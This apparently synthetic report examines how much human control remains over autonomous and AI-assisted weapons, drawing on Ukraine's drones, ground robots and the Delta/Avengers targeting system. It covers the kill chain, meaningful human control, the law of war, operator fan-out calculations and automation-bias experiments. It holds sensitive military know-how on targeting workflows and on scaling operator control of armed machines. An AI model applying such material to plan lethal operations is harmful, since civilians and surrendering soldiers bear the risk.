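# Autonomous weapons and human decision-making in war: supervising lethal machines or controlling them

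## What it means to control a weapon and to supervise one

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. States have yet to agree on an international definition, but such weapons are not new. A land mine is a crude forerunner. The Phalanx, a naval gun that automatically searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires on them, was first installed on a ship in 1980, according to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012). Unlike the Phalanx, which defends the ship that carries it, the weapons now in dispute go out and look for vehicles and people.

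The war in Ukraine has made that dispute practical. Russian and Ukrainian troops launch thousands of drones at each other every day, and pilots still fly most of them, as Hunder reported in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (2026). But the shortage of pilots, enemy attacks on them, and jamming are all reasons to let software do more. One Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*. Jamming is radio interference that cuts the link between a drone and its operator or blocks satellite navigation, and it can leave even a safe and skilled pilot with a blank screen.

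A person controls a weapon by making an informed decision that settles what it attacks, where and when. Supervision means watching a machine that selects these itself, with the power to intervene. A pilot who picks out a truck and flies a drone into it controls the attack. If software picks the trucks while an officer watches on a screen, the officer is supervising and has to intervene before the weapon strikes to prevent an attack.

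### The steps of an attack

Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the sequence from first sighting to strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the American manual on targeting, divides it into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. This means that a force finds something, identifies it, decides whether to strike, carries out the strike and checks the result.

Suppose a sensor picks up a shape on a road behind the enemy's line. At first it is only a detection that might deserve attention. Analysts turn more sensors on it, identify it as a military truck, work out exactly where it is and estimate how long it will stay within reach. They keep it in view because they will probably have to identify it again if they lose it.

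The next step requires most of the judgment. Staff check that attacking the truck serves the commander's objectives, that the law of war and the force's own rules on opening fire allow the attack, and that the truck is not on any list of protected sites. They estimate the harm to anyone nearby and choose a weapon, and someone with the authority approves the attack. According to the manual, all this can take time. The crew must then receive and understand the order, and they keep checking for changes that might affect the decision. Afterwards someone assesses the damage and may recommend a second strike.

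The manual also says that when the aircraft that spots a target carries the weapon, finding and identifying the target can happen almost together, and approval can be much shorter. A cheap drone with a camera and an explosive charge is one such aircraft. Some of the speedup that people now blame on AI therefore comes from putting the camera and the weapon on one machine.

Software can do at least part of every step in targeting. Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed*, by the retired US Army targeting officer Jesse Crifasi, describes programs that recognize objects, combine sensor data, rank targets, match weapons to them and estimate damage from images. Crifasi wants people to keep making the legal judgments, and rejects methods whose output cannot be explained, because a commander has to justify an attack. Ukraine already uses AI to fly drones at targets and to help plan operations.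 Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defense ministry's AI center, told Hunder that the goal is a single system that recommends decisions at every level from the frontline unit to strategic command.

In the recent fighting with Iran, the US military used AI to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to a Pentagon official's sworn declaration cited in Schogol's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (2026). That averages one target about every three minutes. The average does not show how long anyone examined a given target, since staffs work in parallel and may have prepared some strikes long before. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Schogol that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. A program that sorts pictures for an analyst supports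 it and a drone that makes the decision to strike controls it, but a program that recommends a target every few minutes to a tired officer is harder to classify.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers usually describe a person's position in the chain in terms of a "loop." Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic defined three such positions in 2012, and The Cipher Brief uses nearly the same definitions today.

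With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack before the machine carries it out. An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), compares this to a pistol, which fires only when someone pulls the trigger. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks without approval while a person watches and can stop it. Cruise control is similar, since the car holds its own speed but the driver can take over. With a human out of the loop, the machine selects and attacks targets with no person approving, watching or able to stop it, much like a mousetrap, which usually snaps when nobody is watching.

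The boundaries between having a person in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop are not sharp. *Warfare* treats a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its sector as out of the loop, because a person's ability to monitor and react is so far behind the machine's. But the gun has an off switch, and one could argue that the switch puts a person on the loop. Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down rockets, is even harder to classify. *Warfare* groups it with the sentry gun, but Human Rights Watch described an operator who gets a recommendation a split second after detection and must decide at once whether to fire, which nominally puts a human in the loop.

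Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous whenever supervision is so limited that the person is "effectively" out of the loop. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon also includes weapons under human supervision, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out. Neither definition specifies how many seconds a supervisor needs. The military analyst Peter W. Singer wrote that operators of a land-based version of the Phalanx that US forces used in Iraq had half a second for a veto, and that few would challenge what they saw as the machine's better judgment. Psychologists use the term automation bias for this tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

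Some lawyers would drop the "loop" labels. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that the Pentagon should stop evaluating AI by where the person stands in relation to the loop and instead ask how, and to what extent, people retain control over the process. Law professor Rebecca Crootof, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?*, made the related complaint that everyone can support a human in the loop while disagreeing about what it means in practice, so the phrase gives designers little direction. The labels are still useful for describing who has to act before a weapon fires, but they don't cover what that person knows.

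### Meaningful human control

The best-known attempt to fill that gap began as a criticism of the British government. In March 2013 a minister told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had suggested otherwise. It described an unmanned aircraft that looks for a type of target and reports to a supervisor. It said that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the system properly applied the rules of war.

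In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36, a British group that campaigns to limit harm from weapons, argued that a promise of human control means little until someone spells out what the control consists of. The group asked for "meaningful human control" over each individual attack, with three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the area, why a particular object has been suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

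Article 36 argued that meaningful human control clearly takes more than a person setting some limits to a weapon's mission, which nobody envisages leaving out. In the group's view, one attack may include several objects, but control stops being meaningful once a machine carries out a series of attacks that each need fresh consideration. Two years later, Article 36 (2015) wrote that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction. The phrase "meaningful human control" had become a central theme of United Nations discussions by 2014, according to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025), and it still has no universally accepted definition.

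The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, then at Delft, proposed a theory of control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They start by observing that a person can be present, and even cause the outcome, without having the kind of control that matters for blame. They borrow from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of free will, on which people are responsible for an act when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. If a commander acts through a machine, the machine is part of that process, and both conditions apply to the process as a whole.

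The first test, which they call tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. They use the philosopher Robert Nozick's analysis of knowledge. A system tracks whether children are present at the target if it would report them if they were there and would not report them if they weren't, across a wide range of circumstances and not just the ones its makers tried. Because software that learns from data is never certain, they allow for a threshold of reliability. The system must also act on what it detects. If the presence of children is the commander's reason to hold fire, the system must stop the attack when it detects them.

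High test scores do not establish that software has learned to recognize targets by the right features. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a program that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies well because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have called a husky in snow a wolf. Software trained to recognize a target class, such as "truck", could fail in the same way on a road unlike those in its training pictures.

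Their other test is tracing. It must be possible to trace the system's acts to at least one person who designs or uses it and is in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the programmers know the software's limits but think its use is the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overrates the software. Nobody satisfies the test, because no one person has both kinds of understanding. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines the resulting responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

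On this account, a person can control an attack without deciding on it at the last minute. This departs from Article 36's position that every attack needs a human decision, and gives some support to those who think careful planning before launch can be enough. But in 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judged that the robots of the time failed the tracking test on an open battlefield, and doubted that commanders understood the machines well enough to pass the tracing test. Control also does not guarantee good conduct, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is both in control of the weapon and guilty of wrongdoing. The two tests do not explicitly require the power to recall a weapon, but a drone that can no longer receive messages from its commander will not respond when the commander's reasons change.

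### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

Anyone who plans or orders an attack has three duties under the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. Proportionality means not attacking when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military gain. Precaution means doing what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and calling off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive.

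Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that robots could never meet these standards. It reasoned that telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter requires an understanding of human intentions that machines lack. That argument weakens as machines improve. The group Article 36 made another argument that doesn't depend on what machines can do. It said that nobody can state the point at which an attack becomes disproportionate, so someone has to make a moral judgment each time, and that the law gets its force from people who could break it but choose to comply. On this view, even a machine that always reached the right answer would change what the law is.

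The Ministry of Defence's 2011 note described the same duties as very hard for software to carry out. Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, shares that view in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) but still insists that people answer for the result. He argues that a commander who uses an autonomous system is using a weapon, and that the three duties remain with the commander and the state.

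### A link, time and attention

Carey also says that approving each strike in practice requires a working link between weapon and operator, enough time for the operator to decide, and enough attention left over from other tasks to decide properly. All three are under strain on the Ukrainian front.

The link between operator and drone is the first part of human control to fail. Ukraine's drone commander describes a belt roughly 25 kilometers deep on each side of the front where movement is close to suicidal. Jamming inside the belt routinely cuts this link, and operators often lose control of the drone hundreds of meters before impact. Drones that trail an optical fiber avoid jamming because no jammer can reach the signal.

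Even when the communications link to a weapon works, a person may not have time to decide whether it should fire. The Cipher Brief argues that when many drones attack at once, waiting for a person to approve every interception may lead to more deaths than letting a supervised machine fire within fractions of a second.

Lapses in attention are harder to see. An operator with a clear picture and several minutes to decide can still approve the fortieth target of the shift without scrutinizing it. Carey describes such approval as "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". The Cipher Brief proposes treating approval rates near 100 percent under heavy load as a warning and regularly auditing how often people overrule the software. The audits matter because a high approval rate could also mean that the software is usually right.

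Many drones still have pilots, so the evidence does not support Carey's conclusion that the requirement of human approval for every lethal attack is "effectively dead". UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that Ukraine's defense ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stages of interception, although the country has no official policy on autonomous weapons as such. Carey accepts that approval still works over fiber-optic links and in quieter places. But a rule requiring approval can stay in force long after jamming has cut the operator's connection or a crowded screen has left the operator unable to assess each target.

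### Whether supervision is enough

Some of the people building these systems expect the human role to shrink to supervision and strategy. Tsvok said in the interview, also published as Cyprus Mail's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts new paradigm of warfare* (2026), that Ukraine keeps a human in the loop on combat decisions. He added that AI could eventually become faster than people, who would then slow those decisions down. Competition adds to the pressure to reduce the human role. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman told Schogol that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace people with AI, but his example, a gun that fires at movement, was hypothetical.

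Carey thinks a smaller human role can be enough if commanders are responsible for choices they can make at human speed with adequate information, such as what a machine may attack and where. The Cipher Brief proposes keeping human approval for slow, high-stakes decisions and openly admitting where people cannot keep up.

Others see this as giving up control. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove people from targeting completely. A Ukrainian drone pilot who goes by Kasper told War Room (2025) that AI may help with targeting only after a person has identified the threat. 24 Канал's *Автономність без контролю* (2026) reported that Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, has warned of losing control over military AI.

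Carey and Article 36 both want a person to be accountable for the killing. They disagree about whether a decision made in advance about a type of target and an area can replace a decision about a particular truck and anyone beside it. Part of this disagreement is factual, and the answer will vary with the quality of the software and how quickly civilians can wander into the area. The rest depends on whether the law requires a good result or a human judgment.

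Weapons differ too much for one answer to cover them all, but the same questions can be put to each:

- Who made the last human decision, at the latest point where a person could still choose or stop the attack?
- What did that person know about the target, the surroundings and the machine?
- Once the weapon was on its way, could anyone still stop it, and until when?

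## Ground robots and the move from one operator per machine to one for many

Ukraine is sending machines to the front largely because it is short of soldiers. When Mykhailo Fedorov became defense minister in January 2026, he disclosed that 200,000 troops were absent without leave and that two million men of military age were evading mobilization, according to The Cipher Brief. Frontline units operate at 50 to 60 percent of their authorized strength, and some at 30 percent.

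The soldiers who remain have trouble getting to and from the front. Ukrainian sources cited in the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) said that in 2024 drones threatened anything that moved within at most two kilometers of the front. By August 2025 that zone extended at least ten kilometers. Near the town of Dobropillya, soldiers were walking up to 14 kilometers to deliver supplies because vehicles rarely survived the trip. Army medics traditionally try to get the wounded to treatment within a "golden hour", but The Cipher Brief reports that evacuation now takes 24 to 72 hours. An American veteran fighting in Ukraine said that a friend lost a leg because of the delay, though the shrapnel wound should have been easy to treat.

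Drone crews are in danger too, even well behind the front. Since 2024 Rubicon, Russia's elite drone unit, has attacked the people and equipment that keep Ukrainian drones flying. One brigade lost most of its operators in a week, and another lost most of its vehicles, launch sites and antennas. Fedorov said the country "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". The near-term plan is to let operators fly drones from anywhere in Ukraine, and the ultimate goal is full drone autonomy. Either step would get operators out of danger, but only full autonomy would also remove them from the decision.

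### Assaults without infantry

The Star's *The killer robots are coming* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes how Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade attacked a trench in the Kharkiv region in the summer of 2025. The Ukrainian army had already lost soldiers there, so this time the brigade sent small remote-controlled vehicles, each carrying 30 kilograms of explosives. An aerial drone dropped a bomb to help clear a path, and one vehicle drove in and exploded while the others stayed back to monitor the attack. A cardboard sign reading "We want to surrender" then appeared above the trench, and two Russian soldiers walked over to the Ukrainian lines.

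The brigade announced the operation on July 9, 2025, and called it the first battlefield capitulation to robots. Infantry entered only after the surrender, according to Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*. The commander, Mykola Zinkevych, said the position fell "without a single shot being fired", as Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko reported in *‘Robots don’t bleed’*. His claim does not count the bomb and the exploding vehicle used in the attack as shots.

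The law of armed conflict forbids attacking people who have clearly surrendered, but surrender is hard for any weapon to handle. Software trained to find soldiers might well detect these two without recognizing that their cardboard sign meant surrender. The people watching through the cameras were miles away, but they could read the sign and hold back the remaining vehicles.

A spokesperson for another Ukrainian brigade, Khartiia, had claimed an earlier attack without infantry in December 2024 near the village of Lyptsi, as reported in Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones*. Later attacks have been more elaborate. In February 2026 Khartiia's corps attacked a school in Kupiansk where Russian troops stored ammunition and had hung nets over the windows to keep drones out. The drivers and pilots sent commands through radio relays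 from a city far from the front. One robot fired rockets to force the Russians away from the windows, and two others drove up to or into the building and exploded. The building collapsed with at least nine soldiers inside, Lieutenant Andrii Kopach told the newspaper.

One man crawled out, and an exploding drone killed him. It is unclear from the published account whether he was still fighting, trying to surrender or too badly wounded to do either. That affects whether the strike was lawful, but not who controlled the drone.

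In November 2026 Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots at Russian lines without any soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). Ground robots are slower and easier to see than small drones, and most last about a day before the battery dies or the enemy destroys them. When they do clear a trench, soldiers still have to come to hold it, or at least to change the robots' batteries.

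### Forty-five days at a crossroads

The best-known defensive mission used one robot, a Droid TW 12.7, which is a tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun. Zinkevych's company used it in place of an infantry team at a contested crossroads for 45 days. A spokesperson quoted in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) called it Ukraine's first fully robotic defense of a position and dated it to the summer of 2025. An interview with Zinkevych in Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off Russians* dates it to December. But Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* reported the mission in November, and the company was founded only in September, so the mission most likely took place in autumn.

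"Held" overstates what the robot did. Zinkevych told Business Insider that it served at several positions and left every two days for maintenance, which took four hours at first and two after the company bought spare batteries. Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks* reports that it drove forward each day and withdrew to cover each evening. The maintenance crew sheltered about four kilometers from the line of contact, well within reach of Russian drones. These accounts come from the unit, its parent corps and the manufacturer, all of which have an interest in the robot's success, and the company was raising money from the public for more robots.

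The firing procedure is clearer than the dates. Aerial drones watched the area and reported movement in real time. Once someone had confirmed a threat, the operator, some ten kilometers from the robot, received a signal and fired the machine gun. Even at that distance, the operator made the last human decision for each burst and could stop by not firing again. But the distance made the operator depend on cameras and on whoever had confirmed the threat, with less chance than an infantryman at the crossroads of noticing something outside the cameras' view.

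A remote-controlled gun also fails fairly safely. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) describes the operator's need for a constant link as the main difficulty. Jamming, weather or terrain can interrupt a radio signal, and a blast or rough ground can sever a fiber-optic cable. If the link breaks, a gun that only a person can fire stops shooting instead of continuing by itself, though the unit may lose the crossroads as a result. Olena Kryzhanivska, the defense analyst who first reported the mission, told Washington Technology that Ukrainians oppose letting ground robots decide to kill because children and elderly people still live in the areas where the army fights.

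### What most of the robots do

Ukraine's ground robots do more supply and evacuation work than footage of armed robots suggests. Ukrainian forces used them to complete 203,019 such missions from January to November 2026, according to defense ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. The monthly count rose from 7,511 in January to 31,769 in November. The robots bring ammunition, food and water forward and help carry the wounded back. Specialists from Brave1, the government's defense technology cluster, verify the results.

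Assaults with armed robots numbered only in the "dozens" by September, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Even in the units that rely most on robots, about 19 of every 20 tasks are supply or evacuation, Farr (2026) writes in *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second*. The Star attributed more than 9,000 missions in March 2026 to robots armed with explosives, guns or rockets. It almost certainly mislabeled them, because the ministry's figure for that month, 9,072, comes from a series that the ministry describes as supply and evacuation.

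Supply robots keep soldiers off dangerous roads, but they take up a great deal of operators' time. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, one Ukrainian unit's robot made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, or almost five hours per trip. If that robot were typical, November's missions would have required about 156,000 hours of driving. According to the RAND commentary, remote control does not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs. Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the 3rd Army Corps, has said robots could cut the need for frontline infantry by up to 30 percent by the end of 2026, but moving an infantryman from the trench to drive a robot does not reduce the number of soldiers the army needs.

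Ukrainian officials told Washington Technology that ground robots are much harder to operate than aerial drones because they meet far more obstacles, and that a drone pilot cannot simply switch to driving one. An army short of both soldiers and trained operators therefore has good reason to want each operator to run several machines.

### How many machines one person can run

Researchers in robotics call that number the fan-out. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimated it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person must then spend on it before it can go on alone. The estimate is

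fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a robot can drive by itself for four minutes and then needs one minute of help. During those four minutes, the operator can help four other robots for a minute each, then return to the first. One operator can therefore run five robots. This number, the fan-out, is the four minutes of neglect time divided by the one minute of help, plus one. A robot that someone has to steer all the time has a neglect time of zero, so its fan-out is one. Most Ukrainian ground robots are close to that.

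The five-machine schedule leaves the operator no spare time. It also assumes that the robots need help one at a time and that the operator can switch between them without first working out what each has been doing.

Jamming can worsen both quantities. If it degrades the video so much that each check takes four minutes instead of one, the fan-out drops from five to two. If it also throws the robots off course so that they need help after one minute, the fan-out is 1.25, which in practice means one machine. When the link fails completely, the operator cannot attend to the robot, which might stop, drive home or carry on, depending on how its makers and users set it up beforehand. One partial remedy is a mesh network, in which drones, robots and ground stations relay commands for one another. Ryan O'Leary, a former commander of a volunteer unit in Ukraine, told the Milwaukee Independent that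 such a network is "essentially a prerequisite" for using ground robots at scale.

Simultaneous alarms can overload an operator even when every communications link works. If five armed robots report possible enemy soldiers at the same moment, and a sound decision about each takes a minute, the operator won't look at the fifth robot's picture for four minutes. If the soldiers will be gone or will have destroyed the robot within two minutes, the operator can make sound decisions about only two of the five reports. The operator could instead spend 24 seconds on each report. A human would then still approve every shot, but with less than half the time needed to judge it.

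Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008) added this kind of waiting to the model in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. They counted the time a vehicle waits in a queue, the time an operator needs to get reoriented and the time the operator takes to notice a problem. In their simulation of one person managing several unmanned aircraft, including these delays cut the predicted number of vehicles by up to 67 percent. Failure to notice was the largest source of delay. Capacity still fell by 36 percent in a highly automated arrangement where the system proceeds unless the operator objects, a result especially relevant to weapons. An operator expected to manage five robots could manage fewer than two after a 67 percent cut, or about three after a 36 percent cut.

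The formula was made for robots in general and treats driving and killing alike. For a weapon, the robot's behavior during the neglect time matters more than the number of robots per operator. One person can control five armed robots that drive themselves into position, provided that each holds fire until the operator gives permission. If the same five open fire unless someone stops them, the operator is supervising them, and when all five raise an alarm at once, four may shoot before anyone has looked. A commander who requires permission to fire accepts that some targets will escape and some robots will be lost. Under enemy attack, the soldiers whom the robots are protecting may be lost too.

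### Group control in practice

Ratios in combat are still modest. According to dev.ua, group missions with software from the company Swarmer typically use one reconnaissance drone and two strike drones. Three people run them instead of nine, which is still one person per drone. Another system covered by dev.ua controls up to five fiber-optic drones from one station, where three pilots can work at once. Swarmer has tested 25 drones together and plans a test with 100. One person would need an hour and forty minutes to check 100 drones for a minute each.

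In November 2026 Ukraine announced that it was expanding group control of drones, beginning with cargo. The operator marks an area on a map and software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026). The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation. The operator sees them all in one interface, switches between them with a click, and takes manual control only in the final minutes. The Da Vinci Wolves, an assault battalion among the first to use the system regularly, doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry gives neither the number of drones per operator nor the battalion's earlier number of deliveries, so the doubling does not show how many drones one person can control at once.

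The design nevertheless fits the formula. The long flight is neglect time and the manual ending is interaction time. If the flight took 20 minutes and the ending four, one person could in theory run six drones, and launching them one after another would help keep them from arriving together. A late delivery is usually tolerable. With armed drones, however, the final minutes are when the pilot would see who is standing beside the truck, and if several drones needed attention at that point, the pilot could miss the chance to call off a strike. One person can manage a group of drones in flight and still control each attack, as long as each drone can wait until the pilot is free.

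By September 2026 Fedorov had left the government and was starting a private venture, the Army of Robots. YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026) reports that the venture's goal is for robots and drones to take a Russian position within a year, working together under shared algorithms and without infantry. Ukrainian units have already taken positions without sending infantry into the fight, so the new element would be the algorithms. How much the operators would still decide depends on whether those algorithms only coordinate movement or also choose targets.

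### The duty to spare soldiers

Fedorov's slogan, "Robots should fight, not people", has a counterpart in philosophy. In *Moral Predators*, Bradley Jay Strawser (2010) argued that states have a duty to use remotely piloted aircraft when these can do the job. He reasoned that it is wrong to order someone to risk their life for a good end if a safer means would achieve it just as well, so a commander who can send a bomb disposal robot should not send a person. He held that the same applies to pilots, provided that the war is just and the remote weapon does not make the fighting less just, for instance by killing more civilians.

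Critics fear that a government whose soldiers are safe will find it easier to start a war. Human Rights Watch raised this concern in its 2012 report on autonomous weapons, and added that the burden of war would shift further onto civilians. John Kaag and Sarah Kreps (2012), in *The Moral Hazard of Drones*, also warned that low risk to one's own side makes force more tempting. Strawser answered that the danger to soldiers in a just war is present and fairly certain, while the unjust wars that safer weapons might encourage are speculative. It seems harsh to keep soldiers in danger now to discourage future politicians from starting wars.

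The objection is weak in Ukraine's case, because Ukraine is defending itself against an invasion. But weapons spread, and Russia is also fielding ground robots for supply, evacuation and combat. Russia has continued the war despite very heavy losses, which suggests that casualties do not restrain every government. They may restrain others, especially where voters can punish leaders for them. It is hard to measure how many wars the fear of casualties has prevented.

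Even if Strawser is right, his argument mainly supports moving people away from danger. The operators who attacked the school in Kupiansk were already in a distant city, and giving each of them five robots would not have made them safer. It might have spared other soldiers by letting the same number of operators send more robots to the front. That benefit can justify having one person guide many machines on a supply run. For machines that shoot, Strawser's own condition applies, since the duty to choose the safer method holds only if that method does not put civilians or surrendering soldiers at greater risk.

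## Software that lists targets for people to approve

Software now helps people find targets for drones and robots to attack. Ukraine's Avengers program searches video from drones and fixed cameras for Russian vehicles and equipment. It doesn't fire weapons. People confirm what it finds and decide whether to attack, which puts a human in the loop. But the list of targets can grow faster than people can check it, just as one operator can have too many robots to supervise.

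### From a video frame to a strike

Avengers works inside Delta, the Ukrainian military's battle management system. Volunteers began building Delta in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas, and the defense ministry took it over in 2023, according to *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Delta now combines drone video, satellite images, radio intercepts and soldiers' reports.

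The Avengers team trained its first models in 2022 on footage from cameras along major roads. That footage became much less useful when Russian forces left northern Ukraine, and the team turned to drone video, in which vehicles vary in size and appear from changing angles. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how the team now trains small models for particular kinds of footage and tests them on separate images that include camouflaged tanks and tanks under anti-drone nets.

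In Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the American assistance group for Ukraine, describes how people review the software's detections. An operator has thirty live video feeds on a screen. When Avengers detects a probable vehicle, an alert flashes beside the feed. Someone reviews the picture, classifies the object and publishes it on Delta's map with its coordinates, the time, an image and the name of the user who reported it. Reviewers classify an object only as far as the evidence allows, so they can enter "car" or "unknown" and don't have to accept or reject the software's guess.

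The commander responsible for the area can then attack with whatever weapon is available, often without asking a higher headquarters. To help assign targets, a part of Delta called Target Hub lets staff rank them and see which ones another unit is already handling, according to the Ukrainian defense ministry's *DELTA has introduced a module that facilitates the coordination of fire missions*. Ukraine's 8th Corps, which tested it in combat, compares it to a taxi app because the software shows which units can reach the target and the command picks one. Written reports used to take up to three days to go up the chain of command and back, the corps said in Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes*.

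Méheut and Konovalova (2026) watched a similar system at work in an underground command post for their New York Times report, *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*. Colored frames on the drone video marked Russian equipment in green, Ukrainian forces in blue and doubtful cases in orange. A red frame appeared around a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer logged the soldier's position, which put a marker on the map for every nearby unit to see, and within minutes three attack drones were in the air. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and video to two other drone teams.

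Who makes the last human decision depends on the weapon. A drone pilot sees the target again through the drone's camera and can still turn away while the link holds. An artillery crew usually cannot see what it is firing at, and nobody can call back a shell. Whoever orders the crew to fire may rely almost entirely on the record in Delta, unless another drone still has the target in view. A staff officer in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps told The New York Times that the time from reporting a position to the first artillery round has fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five.

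That makes the first review especially important. If the reviewer labels a farm truck as military, the analyst, the commander and the gun crew may all accept the label without checking it. Delta keeps the image and a way to contact the drone crew, so the others can check the label themselves if they take the time.

### Twelve thousand items a week

Kateryna Chernohorenko, a deputy defense minister, said in September 2024 that Avengers automatically detected 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week, which is the best-known figure for the software. The Ukrainian defense ministry's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* does not specify whether a truck that three drones film counts once or three times. The Cipher Brief later gave the figure as "up to 12,000 enemy assets per week".

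Denys Shmyhal, then a senior member of the Ukrainian government, said that the software identifies 70 percent of unique pieces of enemy equipment in an average of 2.2 seconds, according to UNITED24 Media's *AI-Powered Battle Network*. Digital State, a government website, gives the time as "as little as 2.2 seconds", which would make 2.2 seconds the best case, not the average.

In either version, the software takes 2.2 seconds, and a person's review adds to that. The 70 percent is the share of equipment the software finds. The share of alerts that are false matters more to the reviewer, and it can't be calculated from the 70 percent. A program could find 70 percent of all tanks and also flag one tractor for every tank it finds.

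Twelve thousand items a week is about 71 an hour around the clock. Reviewing them would take 800 staff hours a week at four minutes each, or about 67 at 20 seconds each.

In 20 seconds, a reviewer can look at the image, agree that the shape is a vehicle and perhaps tell a truck from a tank. In four minutes, the reviewer could also replay the video, look for people nearby, read the object's history in Delta and message the drone crew. Neither is long enough to find out what no camera or crew can see, such as who is in the back of the truck.

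Eight hundred hours a week is full-time work for 20 people, which is very little for an entire army. The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted staff will "rubber-stamp" the software's output, but the weekly total alone does not show that they have to. The greater problem is that alerts come in bursts. If a Russian assault puts 15 vehicles in front of one officer within five minutes, the officer has 20 seconds for each, when delay is most dangerous.

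The volume has probably grown since 2024, when soldiers were adding more than 600,000 enemy objects a month to Delta's map. By mid-2026 they were adding more than 8 million objects of all kinds a month, according to the Ukrainian defense ministry's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. Monthly confirmed drone strikes nearly doubled between January and June, to 200,218.

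People probably still do most of the searching. Delta carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, while a detection system trained on Avengers data processes just over 100,000 a month, according to ministry figures that Janes, a defense publisher, reported in August 2026. If both figures count streams the same way, the detection system searches less than 5 percent of the video.

### When people follow bad advice

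Experiments give some idea of how often a reviewer will accept a wrong recommendation. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide, from features such as tail shape, whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

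The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent among those with a moderate background, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Some knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to follow a machine than none. But switching is not always automation bias, since switching after good advice is sensible.

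Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) separated the two in *What is Human in Judgment?*. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They compared results from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the visible features against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the civilians.

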